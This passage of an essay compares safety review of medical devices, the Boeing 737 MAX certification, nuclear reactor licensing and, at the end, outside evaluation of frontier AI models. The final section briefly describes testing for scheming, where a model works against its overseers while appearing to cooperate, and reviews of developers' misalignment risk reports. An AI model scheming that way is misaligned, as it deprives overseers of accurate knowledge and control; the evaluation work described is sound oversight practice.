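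Medical devices that use AI also tend to go through 510(k), often with little or no testing on patients. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues looked at 950 of these devices and found that 60 had been recalled, most commonly because of wrong diagnoses or measurements. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and FDA clearance date.

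About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. Part of that difference may come from the age of the products, because any recall of a device cleared only a year ago must be an early one. The link between recalls and missing validation is better evidence that testing these devices on patients, or at least on patients' data, would catch faults that a comparison with older software misses. However, public companies' devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, a larger difference than for missing validation. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors press these companies to launch quickly, but large companies may also sell more units and so hear about more faults.

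### The implants nobody tested

Europe leaves much of its device review to private organisations called notified bodies, which governments authorise to check products before companies sell them. The German inspection company TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants. It audited PIP's quality system, meaning the company's procedures and records for making implants to the required standard, but did not test the silicone in the implants PIP sold.

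In 2001 PIP began replacing the required medical-grade silicone in its breast implants with a cheaper industrial kind. It sold these implants until 2010, when the French authorities discovered the fraud and ordered a recall. The implants were more likely to rupture than approved ones. *Recalls of Cardiac Implants in the Last Decade* reports that about 300,000 women in 65 countries were affected.

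In November 2010, Makower and colleagues wrote that no available information suggested that Europe's faster reviews had compromised patients' safety. France had recalled PIP's implants earlier that year. The fraud had gone unnoticed for nine years, so the absence of known harm was weak evidence that European review was working.

A longer audit of PIP's paperwork might not have exposed a deliberate fraud. One thorough test before the first sale would not have exposed it either, because PIP had used the proper silicone before 2001. Inspectors needed to keep buying finished implants and testing the contents, as NHTSA buys and tests cars, or to compare the company's purchases of medical-grade silicone with the number of implants it sold. Either check could have been quite cheap and would not have delayed the sale of a safe implant.

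## What does aviation show about leaving review to the manufacturer?

The private body that certified PIP's implants was a separate company from PIP, but in aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets the aircraft maker's own engineers do much of the official review. The practice dates to the 1920s, and flying has become very safe since then. But the FAA spent about five years certifying the Boeing 737 MAX without fully understanding software that later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

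### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides aircraft certification into seven phases. The company first briefs the agency on its design and applies for a certificate. The agency then sets the "certification basis", the list of rules this aircraft must meet. If the design has unusual features, the FAA can add special conditions, grant exemptions or accept another way of reaching the same level of safety.

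Next, the company writes certification plans that explain how it will show that the aircraft meets each rule, for example through a calculation, a simulation or a flight test. The FAA evaluates these plans in advance. It also audits the company's manufacturing, inspects the prototypes and oversees flight tests. If everything complies, the FAA issues a type certificate for the design. A separate production certificate lets the company mass-produce the aircraft.

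The FAA says that certifying a new airliner takes five to nine years, and that an amended certificate for a changed design typically takes three to five. These are rough ranges, not measured averages, but the official time limits are consistent with them. EASA, the European regulator, allows five years for a large aircraft and can extend this, according to its *Aircraft certification*. American applications for airliners also last five years unless the FAA agrees to a longer period, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

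Siemens, which sells software to aircraft makers, reports that certifying the Boeing 787 took eight years and more than 200,000 hours of FAA experts' time. That is roughly a dozen people working full-time throughout. Much of the five to nine years of certification isn't delay, because the company is still designing, building and testing the aircraft.

### The lighter path for changed designs

The MAX went through the shorter review process because it was a new version of an existing aircraft. It was the twelfth model derived from the original 737, which the FAA certified in 1967.

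*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, describes the rules for changed aircraft designs. A company must normally show that the changed parts, and any parts they affect, meet the latest rules. It can use older rules if the change isn't significant, or if meeting the latest ones would be impractical or add little safety. Nobody has to reassess the unaffected parts.

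One exception let Boeing leave a modern alert system out of the 737 MAX. These systems, common on newly certified types since 1982, show pilots what has failed and help them decide which warning to deal with first. The FAA accepted that adding one would be impractical and expensive, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The staff think the system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

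The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule on changed designs. The rule worked well enough for separate changes, but it didn't require anyone to examine how they would work together. Reviewing a medical device by comparing it with an older one has a similar weakness, since a reviewer who concentrates on the differences may never look at the new device as a whole.

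It isn't clear how different the FAA thought the MAX was. One of its web pages calls the changes from the previous 737 "major", while the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification* calls them "minor".

### Why the FAA delegates

The FAA can authorise a company to set up a unit of its own employees who act on the agency's behalf. These employees approve documents and decide whether parts of the design comply with the rules. The FAA oversees the unit and can keep any decision for itself.

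Delegation saves the FAA from hiring the staff who do the delegated work. Its certification service has more than 1,300 engineers, scientists, inspectors, test pilots and other staff to oversee nearly all civil aircraft, engines and propellers in the United States. Boeing's delegated unit alone had about 1,500. To replace that unit, the FAA would have to more than double the service's staff, largely by hiring people with the same skills Boeing needs.

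Other countries delegate too, and Congress has repeatedly told the FAA to delegate more. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation doesn't compromise safety in itself, provided the regulator stays involved and oversees it properly.

The FAA's staffing made that difficult. The review team counted 45 people in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, 24 of them engineers. The office assigned only two technical staff to each of Boeing's five aircraft programmes, and some of them were new engineers. Human factors, the study of how people interact with machines, turned out to matter a great deal, but the FAA had very few experts in it.

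On the MAX, the FAA initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the certification plans. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the certification, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. For most of the certification work, Boeing employees decided whether the company had complied, although the FAA issued the final certificate and rejects the idea that companies certify their own aircraft.

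### How MCAS became more dangerous

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a slightly different position, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS was triggered based on the angle at which the aircraft met the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

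Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. Test flights then showed that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably when close to stalling at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing's programme leaders approved a new version that could move the stabiliser further at low speed, which meant MCAS could now act during much more ordinary flying.

Boeing relied on pilots to correct any MCAS malfunction. Following FAA guidance for test flights, it assumed that a pilot would take one second to notice a problem and three more to respond. At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS would move the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

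The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support these reaction times. The three-second figure dated to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots more closely. A test pilot also knows which fault is coming, while an airline pilot has to work out what is wrong as several alarms go off. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". The four-second calculation also covered only one activation, but MCAS could start again after the pilot had corrected it.

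On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 shortly after it left Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157.

### What the FAA didn't know

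The table shows how information about MCAS did not reach the people who needed it. It draws on the House report and The Columbian's coverage of the inspector general's 2020 timeline of the certification.

| What someone knew before the crashes | Who knew | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| A test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS | Boeing, including four employees with delegated FAA authority | The FAA, as far as the House committee could find |
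| Repeated activation or bad sensor data might be dangerous | A delegated Boeing employee, who raised it internally in 2016 | The FAA |
| A sensor failure could be catastrophic, though Boeing judged it extremely unlikely | Boeing, from an analysis of possible failures | The FAA, which never received the analysis |
| Boeing had made MCAS more powerful at low speed | Boeing and the FAA's test pilots | The FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment |

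The first three rows are cases of missing information. Boeing had a reason to keep attention off MCAS, because it wanted airlines to be able to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training for their pilots. According to the minutes of a Boeing meeting in June 2013, presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system instead, and a colleague with delegated FAA authority agreed.

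This mattered because the FAA relied on manufacturers to say which changes were significant. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) reports that the inspector general found the FAA did not focus on MCAS because Boeing had not identified it as significant. *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (AIN, 2020) adds that Boeing failed to submit certification documents on how much more strongly MCAS could now push the nose down. Not all of this broke the rules; Boeing was not required to tell the FAA about the simulator test, for instance.

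In the last row of the table, unlike the others, the FAA had the information but did not get it to the right person. The engineer who didn't know about the more powerful version recommended letting Boeing's unit oversee the system. The FAA had at first kept the review of MCAS for itself, but late in the process it handed final approval to Boeing, according to Insurance Journal (2020). Officials who also didn't know about the redesign let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Boeing's leaders had approved the redesign only hours before the company asked to remove it.

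The FAA could have made more effort to understand MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found the description of MCAS scattered across several documents, and the important safety analysis reached the FAA too late to influence the design. Because the FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft, it could also have refused to accept documents like these. FAA engineers examined MCAS in detail only after the Lion Air crash, and they concluded that an independent reviewer couldn't have fully understood it from Boeing's safety assessment. If someone at the FAA had seriously tried to understand that assessment in 2016, they might have found the gaps then.

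The review team thinks FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. MCAS used the stabiliser in a way the regulations had never considered, which should have prompted a separate analysis. The team made this judgement with hindsight, but it is believable because people inside Boeing had already spotted parts of the problem. One delegated employee asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

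Boeing's delegated reviewers found part of the defect, but neither Boeing nor the FAA fixed it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated employees who replied said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. They were also supposed to try to settle problems within Boeing before involving the FAA's experts.

FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own specialists, so taking decisions away from the company would not have solved everything. The House report describes one such dispute, over lightning protection on the 787.

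### Was it a failure of the process or of the people?

The House report blames Boeing's design and concealment, along with "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The committee's Republican leaders were milder, saying that the FAA had followed its process and that the agency and Boeing now had to re-evaluate some of their assumptions (Air Freight News, *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement*, 2020).

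The inspector general's office at the Department of Transportation also found in its 2021 audit that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The process itself was flawed, because officials could follow every step and still misunderstand a system that could crash the aircraft.

More time would probably not have helped much. Another year spent on the systems Boeing had called significant would have delayed certification without leading the FAA to examine MCAS. The certification already took about five years, near the top of the FAA's usual range for a changed design. The Department of Transportation OIG (2020) dates Boeing's application to January 2012, and the joint review dates it to June.

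The review was also deep in some ways. The FAA could refuse the certificate, and its pilots tested MCAS in flight. But test flights mainly show how a system behaves when its sensors are accurate, and both crashes began with a false sensor reading. Someone had to test the assumption that pilots could handle such a reading, using ordinary airline pilots who didn't know to expect it.

### What happened after the first crash

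Monitoring after release was supposed to catch problems that review had missed. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut the electric power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported some of the warnings but not this step, so the next crew didn't know what had worked.

The FAA issued an emergency instruction nine days after the first crash, describing what pilots should do if the stabiliser moved by itself. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing redesigned the software, with a target date of 12 April 2019. The second crash happened a month before that date, while the FAA's report on what it had learned about MCAS was still with its managers.

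The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the Ethiopian crash. China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. The aircraft was still out of service 18 months later. Boeing had avoided extra scrutiny partly to save time and money, but even a six-month investigation of MCAS before release would have taken far less of both than the grounding did. FAA (2022) lists the safety issues the agency considered before letting the MAX fly again, beginning with the single sensor and the repeated commands.

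The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had still inappropriately influenced some of the new tests, in which the FAA used simulators to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The original review had assumed the wrong reaction time.

### Did reform make review deeper or just slower?

In November 2019 the FAA took over all issuing of airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, a job it had shared with Boeing. In December 2020 Congress passed a broader reform, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required the FAA to strengthen its oversight and bring in 24 experts to examine Boeing's safety culture. The experts made 53 recommendations in February 2024, a month after a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight. The blowout came from a fault in how Boeing had built the aircraft, which a better review of the design would not have caught.

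Since September 2022, companies with delegated authority have had to investigate any claim that managers interfered with the employees who use that authority, and report the results to the FAA. The employees can also speak to FAA officials at any time. These rules cost little and directly address one reason the warnings about MCAS stayed inside Boeing. They won't help much if employees still think speaking up will damage their careers.

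The FAA has been slower to fix the rules for changed designs. It accepted all 14 recommendations in the inspector general's 2021 audit and promised to act on the last of them by the end of 2025. Two were still open in June 2026, including the one to update the rule that allowed the MAX to be approved without a review of the whole aircraft.

Later certifications have been slow. Flying's *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process* describes significant delays to the MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smallest and largest versions of the MAX, and to the 777X, a larger long-haul aircraft. Boeing planned to deliver the first 777X in 2020, but by October 2025 it had moved the date to 2027.

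It is hard to tell how much of this delay comes from deeper review. *Flying* also mentions problems with the aircraft's design, quality and safety, and the MAX 7 and 10 needed a redesigned engine anti-ice system because the old one could overheat. Waiting for Boeing to fix a real fault improves safety somewhat, unlike waiting in a queue.

Congress also relaxed one of its own requirements. The 2020 law gave Boeing two years to certify the MAX 7 and 10 without the modern alert system that the earlier MAX models lacked. Boeing missed the deadline, and in December 2022 Congress lifted it in return for smaller safety improvements across the MAX fleet. A reasonable argument for lifting it was that different alerts might confuse pilots who fly several versions of the 737. But it also let Boeing keep basing new models on a 1960s design without adding a safety feature that had been common for forty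 years. The FAA has since planned to make certification quicker and cheaper while keeping safety at least as high.

### The case for keeping delegation

Aviation's safety record is the best argument for delegating review to manufacturers. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. *Certified Safe* counted only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington and killed 67 people, but the accident had more to do with managing air traffic than with certifying aircraft.

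This record shows that aircraft can be very safe even when the regulator delegates much of its review, but not that delegation made them safe. Pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and accident investigators also contribute to safety, and there is no comparable group of modern airliners that the FAA certified without delegating. Makers also have unusually strong reasons to be careful, because nobody can hide an airliner crash and investigators usually find the cause. Delegation may work less well where the harm is slow, scattered or hard to trace.

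Still, ending delegation would probably be a mistake. The FAA would need many more specialists, and until it found them, finished aircraft would wait for approval. It would do better to choose more carefully which decisions to keep. Suppose the FAA keeps 13 of every 100 certification plans for its own review, and one of the hundred contains a fatal fault. It has a 13% chance of keeping that plan if it picks at random, but should have a much better chance, with no extra staff, if it picks the plans with the newest and most dangerous features.

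The FAA largely left Boeing to identify what was new on the MAX. Other aviation authorities have published criteria for deciding what a company must show them. These are typically how critical a feature is, how novel it is and whether similar features have caused trouble before. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought MCAS should have counted as novel because it differed in important ways from the version Boeing had put on a military tanker.

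## Does nuclear licensing buy safety with its long reviews?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors. Unlike the FAA, it has its own staff decide whether a design meets the safety rules. They can spend more than 100,000 hours on one reactor design and bill the company for every hour, and the agency can still refuse approval. Nuclear power is therefore a good place to check whether long, detailed review by a powerful regulator makes a technology safer.

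### What the NRC reviews, and in what order

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes two routes to a licence. Under the older one, a company first applies for a construction permit and must describe the site, the proposed design and how the plant would cope with accidents. It applies for an operating licence later, when the design is final, so it risks spending billions on a plant before it knows whether it will be allowed to operate it.

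In 1989 the NRC added a combined licence, which covers construction and operation together. A company can also settle some questions in advance through an early site permit, which approves a site before anyone has chosen a reactor for it, or a design certification, which approves a standard reactor independently of any particular site. The NRC still checks that the finished plant passes the tests listed in its licence before the company may run it.

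On either route, NRC staff review the plant's safety and its effect on the environment. They rely mainly on information from the applicant, although they run some calculations themselves. A separate group of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also gives an opinion on safety. The law requires a hearing before the agency issues a construction permit or combined licence, even if nobody objects.

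The NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) gives the average staff time for past reviews. The table converts that time into fees at the 2024 rate of $317 an hour, leaving out contractors and any work before the application.

| Approval | What it settles | Average staff time | Approximate fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early site permit | Whether the site is suitable | 29,000 hours | $9 million |
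| Design certification | Whether a standard design meets the safety rules | 179,000 hours | $57 million |
| Combined licence | Whether the company may build the plant and, after final checks, run it | 89,000 hours | $28 million |

The NRC bills by the hour because Congress requires it to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. It therefore has even less reason to limit its demands than the regulator in Henry and Ottaviani's model, since the company pays for the hours NRC staff spend requesting studies as well as for the studies.

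Much of the review time goes to formal written questions, which the NRC calls requests for additional information. A company typically gets 30 or 60 days to answer one. Its answer may lead to another question, or to a design change that affects something the staff have already reviewed.

### NuScale's six years

NuScale, an American company, designed a plant with 12 small reactors of 50 megawatts each in an underground pool. Natural circulation would cool them without pumps. The company talked to the NRC for eight years before applying and paid $12 million in fees for that period, according to the NEI (2018), the nuclear industry's trade association. The application, dated 31 December 2016, was 12,000 pages long. The Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design* adds that reviewers could consult more than 2 million further pages.

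The NRC accepted the application in March 2017 and finished its safety review in August 2020, within the planned 42 months. The first phase alone took 115,000 hours, or about 60 people working full-time for 13 months. The NRC certifies a design by writing it into federal regulations, and it did not publish the rule for this design until January 2023. More than two of the six years came after the staff had finished their technical review.

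NuScale reports that it spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labour preparing the application. In 2018 it expected the review to cost another $55 million to $65 million. With the earlier $12 million, that would bring NRC fees to about an eighth of the total. Most of the rest paid for engineering and tests, some of which any careful designer would have done anyway. The NRC made a similar point in *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015), after people misread an estimate of $800 million for another reactor as the price of a licence.

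Much of the review work arose because NuScale applied before it had finished the design. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) says the company was still designing pipes and testing a new type of emergency cooling valve while the staff reviewed them. The valve tests led to numerous design changes during the review. NuScale asked for 60 days to answer each question instead of the 30 the NRC proposed, and met the 60-day deadline about 70% of the time. The NRC also blames itself, since its reviewers worked in separate groups and didn't always know how much their part mattered to safety.

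The review caught serious problems. One of the 29 especially difficult issues the staff tracked involved boron, which the reactor's cooling water contains to absorb neutrons and slow the chain reaction. In some accidents the water would boil and leave its boron behind. The steam would then condense into almost pure water, which could flow back into the core and restart the reaction after the reactor had shut down. The advisory committee warned about this in March 2020, three months after the staff had completed a version of their safety report that was supposed to have no open items, and NuScale changed the design.

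This is good evidence that a second group of reviewers can find what the first missed. But NuScale made some of its other changes on its own initiative, not because of the NRC's review. The NRC also certified the design with three issues left for later applicants to resolve, including whether unstable water flow could damage the tubes in the steam generators.

Nobody has built the certified plant. NuScale moved to a more powerful version, which the NRC approved in May 2025 after a further 22-month review. Its first American customer cancelled its project in 2023 as the expected price of the electricity rose. The Breakthrough Institute's *Lessons from NuScale's Design Certification Process* argues that if a smaller version of a familiar reactor is this hard to license, newer types will be harder still. IEER (2023), a research group critical of the project, blames serious safety concerns and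 rising costs as the company kept changing the design. Both have a point, but the delay probably did the public little harm in this case because no customer had a plant waiting for the certificate.

### Waiting, changing rules and building badly

Critics of nuclear regulation often cite the high price of nuclear plants. That price combines the cost of waiting for a licence, the cost of rule changes during construction, and building costs that have little to do with review.

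The combined licence for the two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took about three and a half years. The NRC issued it in February 2012, and it took more than 11 years after that for the second reactor to get permission to load fuel. Beyond Nuclear, a group that opposes nuclear power, reports on its page *New reactor licensing of U.S. commercial power reactors* that the cost more than doubled from an original $14 billion. Typical fees for a combined licence, including contractors, would be about 0.1% of that.

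Waiting costs a company more than the review fees, because the money it has already spent earns nothing in the meantime. If a company pays 6% interest and has spent $500 million on design, a year's delay costs it $30 million. If it has spent $10 billion on a half-finished plant, the same delay costs $600 million. A late change in the rules can cost much more than a slow review before construction.

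The reactor design used at Vogtle went through one such change before construction. The NRC certified it in January 2006, then required new reactors to withstand the impact of a large aircraft, and did not certify the amended design until December 2011. Finan (2025), in *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency*, attributes much of the delay to Vogtle's licence to that process. (Several other combined licences took six to nine years, but mostly because the applicants had slowed their own spending.)

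Builders had a harder time in the 1970s, because the NRC often changed its requirements during construction. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that American reactors under construction during the 1979 Three Mile Island accident typically cost more than twice as much per unit of capacity as those finished earlier. New safety rules are a plausible cause, but those plants also faced high interest rates and weak demand for electricity, which gave their owners reasons to slow construction.

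In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) broke plant costs into components to apportion the increase more precisely. They found that "soft" costs, such as supervising labour, accounted for over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, which is meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Workers on recent projects were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

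The effects of regulation and productivity can't be cleanly separated, because regulation can also lower productivity. If a crew stands idle until an engineer approves a change, the data show low productivity even if a rule caused the wait. Neither study isolates the cost of waiting for a licence. Still, licensing can't easily explain most of Vogtle's overrun, since nearly all of it came after the licence was issued.

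### What did the depth buy?

American nuclear power has a very good safety record. No death among the public has been traced to radiation from a commercial plant in the United States. Our World in Data estimates that nuclear power worldwide causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima, compared with about 25 for coal and 3 for gas.

These figures also support the case for faster review. NEI argues that inefficient reviews work against safety by holding back advanced reactors. On the estimates above, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would prevent roughly 190 deaths a year if it replaced coal and about 20 if it replaced gas. The American figure for coal is probably lower, since many American coal plants have better pollution controls than average. Faster review would also bring the benefit sooner only if licensing is what is delaying the plant.

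As in aviation, the record doesn't show how much of nuclear power's safety came from review before release. The accidents and near misses are more informative because investigators established what the reviewers had known.

The NRC gave Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, its operating licence in February 1978. In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it had shut. They misread their other instruments and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and people nearby received very little radiation.

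A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that the NRC had concentrated on equipment and on large failures, such as a broken main pipe, and had paid too little attention to small failures and to the people in the control room. The commission also thought the agency was so busy licensing new plants that it neglected the safety of existing ones. Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made a similar mistake before recovering. Nobody passed a clear warning to the operators at Three Mile Island. A longer licensing review would probably have helped less than telling them about that incident.

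A second example is from 2002, when workers making repairs at Davis-Besse found a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through the steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the high-pressure water. No review of the original design could have found the hole, because the corrosion developed after years of operation.

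The NRC had suspected such cracks. In August 2001 it asked the operators of plants like Davis-Besse about their nozzles and wanted the most vulnerable plants inspected by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. FirstEnergy later admitted that employees had given the agency false information about earlier inspections. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC had the power to close the plant, but it relied on the owner's paperwork when it needed a physical inspection of the reactor lid.

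The Fukushima disaster in Japan shows what can happen when the regulator isn't independent. The main safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant and cut off the power that cooled its reactors, and three of them melted down. The Japanese parliament's inquiry concluded in 2012 that the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cause a total loss of power. The regulators had not made TEPCO fix the problem. The inquiry called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company.

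### Faster review since 2024

The ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed with bipartisan support in 2024, directed the NRC to license reactors more efficiently and lowered its fees for advanced designs. Since October 2025, developers of these designs have paid $148 an hour instead of $318. In May 2025, President Trump went further with Executive Order 14300, which limited decisions on new reactors to 18 months and decisions on keeping old ones running to 12. It also directed the NRC to enforce these limits by capping the fees it can collect.

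The NRC gave construction permits to three advanced reactor projects in 2026. The table draws on the NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* and two agency announcements carried by Newsroom America in 2026, *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* and *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years*.

| Project | Type of reactor | Planned review | Actual review |
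|---|---|---|---|
| Kemmerer, Wyoming | Sodium-cooled | 27 months | 18 months, for the staff's safety review only |
| Clinch River, Tennessee | Small boiling-water | 17 months | 14 months |
| Long Mott, Texas | Gas-cooled | 18 months | 18 months |

Comparing these figures with NuScale's 42 months would be misleading, because a construction permit can rest on a preliminary design and all three projects still need an operating licence. Some difficult questions may come up later, when the plant is nearly complete and changes cost more. The Clinch River site had also been through a separate review, which took more than three and a half years and ended in 2019. Dow hasn't yet decided to build the Long Mott plant, which would serve its chemical works, according to August (2026), in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump*.

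Even so, some of the time saving looks real. Reviews by managers, lawyers and the advisory committee had at times taken about a third of the schedule, and Finan describes how the NRC began to run them at the same time instead of one after another. At Kemmerer the review took a third less time than planned but used only 11% fewer resources. This suggests the staff did most of the work they had expected to do and spent less time waiting for each other.

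Hearings are another promising place to save time. Finan cites an Idaho National Laboratory estimate that mandatory hearings had typically delayed a licence by about six months and brought little benefit. The NRC recently completed one in ten weeks, relying mostly on documents. When someone objects to an application, a new rule aims to finish most hearings in about a year and the simplest in six months. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that these hearings will start while staff are still reviewing the application, and that safety standards will stay the same.

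Larger savings would require reviewers to examine less. In 2021 NEI proposed that reviews take under two years and cost less than $10 million. At $318 an hour, $10 million pays for about 31,000 hours of review, roughly a sixth of the average for a design certification. A simpler reactor might need no more than that, but a complicated one would get a much shallower review. The safety problems of drugs approved just before FDA's deadlines suggest that fixed deadlines are also risky.

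### Speed and independence

The executive order also changes what the NRC requires. The agency is revising 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter to its chairman published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). The letter supports efficient regulation but questions whether anyone has assessed how so many changes together affect safety. It also asks for the formal objections that NRC staff have filed, which could show whether reviewers think they are being rushed.

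One proposal would have the NRC drop the principle that plants must keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, even below the legal limit, and use fixed thresholds instead. ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026) reports that the principle is 50 years old and that other countries have adopted it. A group of states has objected to this change and to a plan for lighter oversight of reactors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration Continued Efforts* (2026).

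Critics also fear that the NRC is losing its independence. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, and the White House now reviews the agency's new rules. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, replied that "independence does not mean isolation" and that rising demand for power requires faster licensing (Acharya, 2026). A president can reasonably ask an agency to work faster, but it is more worrying if commissioners think they could lose their jobs for refusing a licence.

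The safety record won't show for a long time whether long reviews make reactors safer. Suppose lighter review made 20 new reactors ten times as dangerous, raising each one's chance of a meltdown from one in 20,000 a year to one in 2,000. The chance of no meltdown in 20 years would still be 82%. Earlier evidence would have to come from the reviews themselves, such as the number of design faults the staff find and the number found only at the operating licence stage.

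The advisory committee that caught NuScale's boron problem is also getting a smaller role. A rule announced in November 2026 limits its reviews to important safety issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Some Democrats in Congress had already objected to a bill that would limit independent reviews (Patteson, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*, 2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the new rule, and it makes sense not to spend a few experts' time on the tenth copy of a familiar reactor. NuScale's cooling system was new enough that the committee would probably still have examined it. The risk is that whoever decides in advance what counts as novel will miss something, as happened with MCAS on the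 737 MAX.

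## How much can outside reviewers of frontier AI see?

The NRC can require a reactor company to answer its questions and can refuse a licence if the answers are poor. The private groups that review frontier AI have neither power, so they see only what the developer agrees to show them. In 2026 some developers agreed to show much more than before but kept considerable control over what reviewers could publish.

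METR, a nonprofit, has reviewed models or safety reports from several leading developers. Apollo Research specialises in testing for scheming, in which a model works against the people overseeing it while appearing to cooperate. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test models for their governments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, another nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators of the company's work.

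### Testing from outside

A reviewer with little access may struggle to find the limits of a model's abilities. In June 2026 METR (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release, mostly through an API, which lets customers send a model requests and receive its replies. METR chose 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find out quickly what the model couldn't do. The model did too well for METR to establish this, and solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed.

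METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic. More time with the same 38 tasks wouldn't have helped much, because METR needed harder ones.

Other reviewers work mainly from the company's documents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Reviewers in this position can check whether a company's conclusions follow from its evidence, but not whether the evidence is accurate or complete.

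Checking the argument can still be useful. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR then wrote an updated review, expecting Anthropic to revise the public version.

METR had deeper access in a pilot that ran from mid-February to mid-March 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the notes a model writes as it works through a problem.

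### Four levels of assurance

These reviews differ so much that readers learn little from the phrase "independently tested" alone. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that make the differences clearer.

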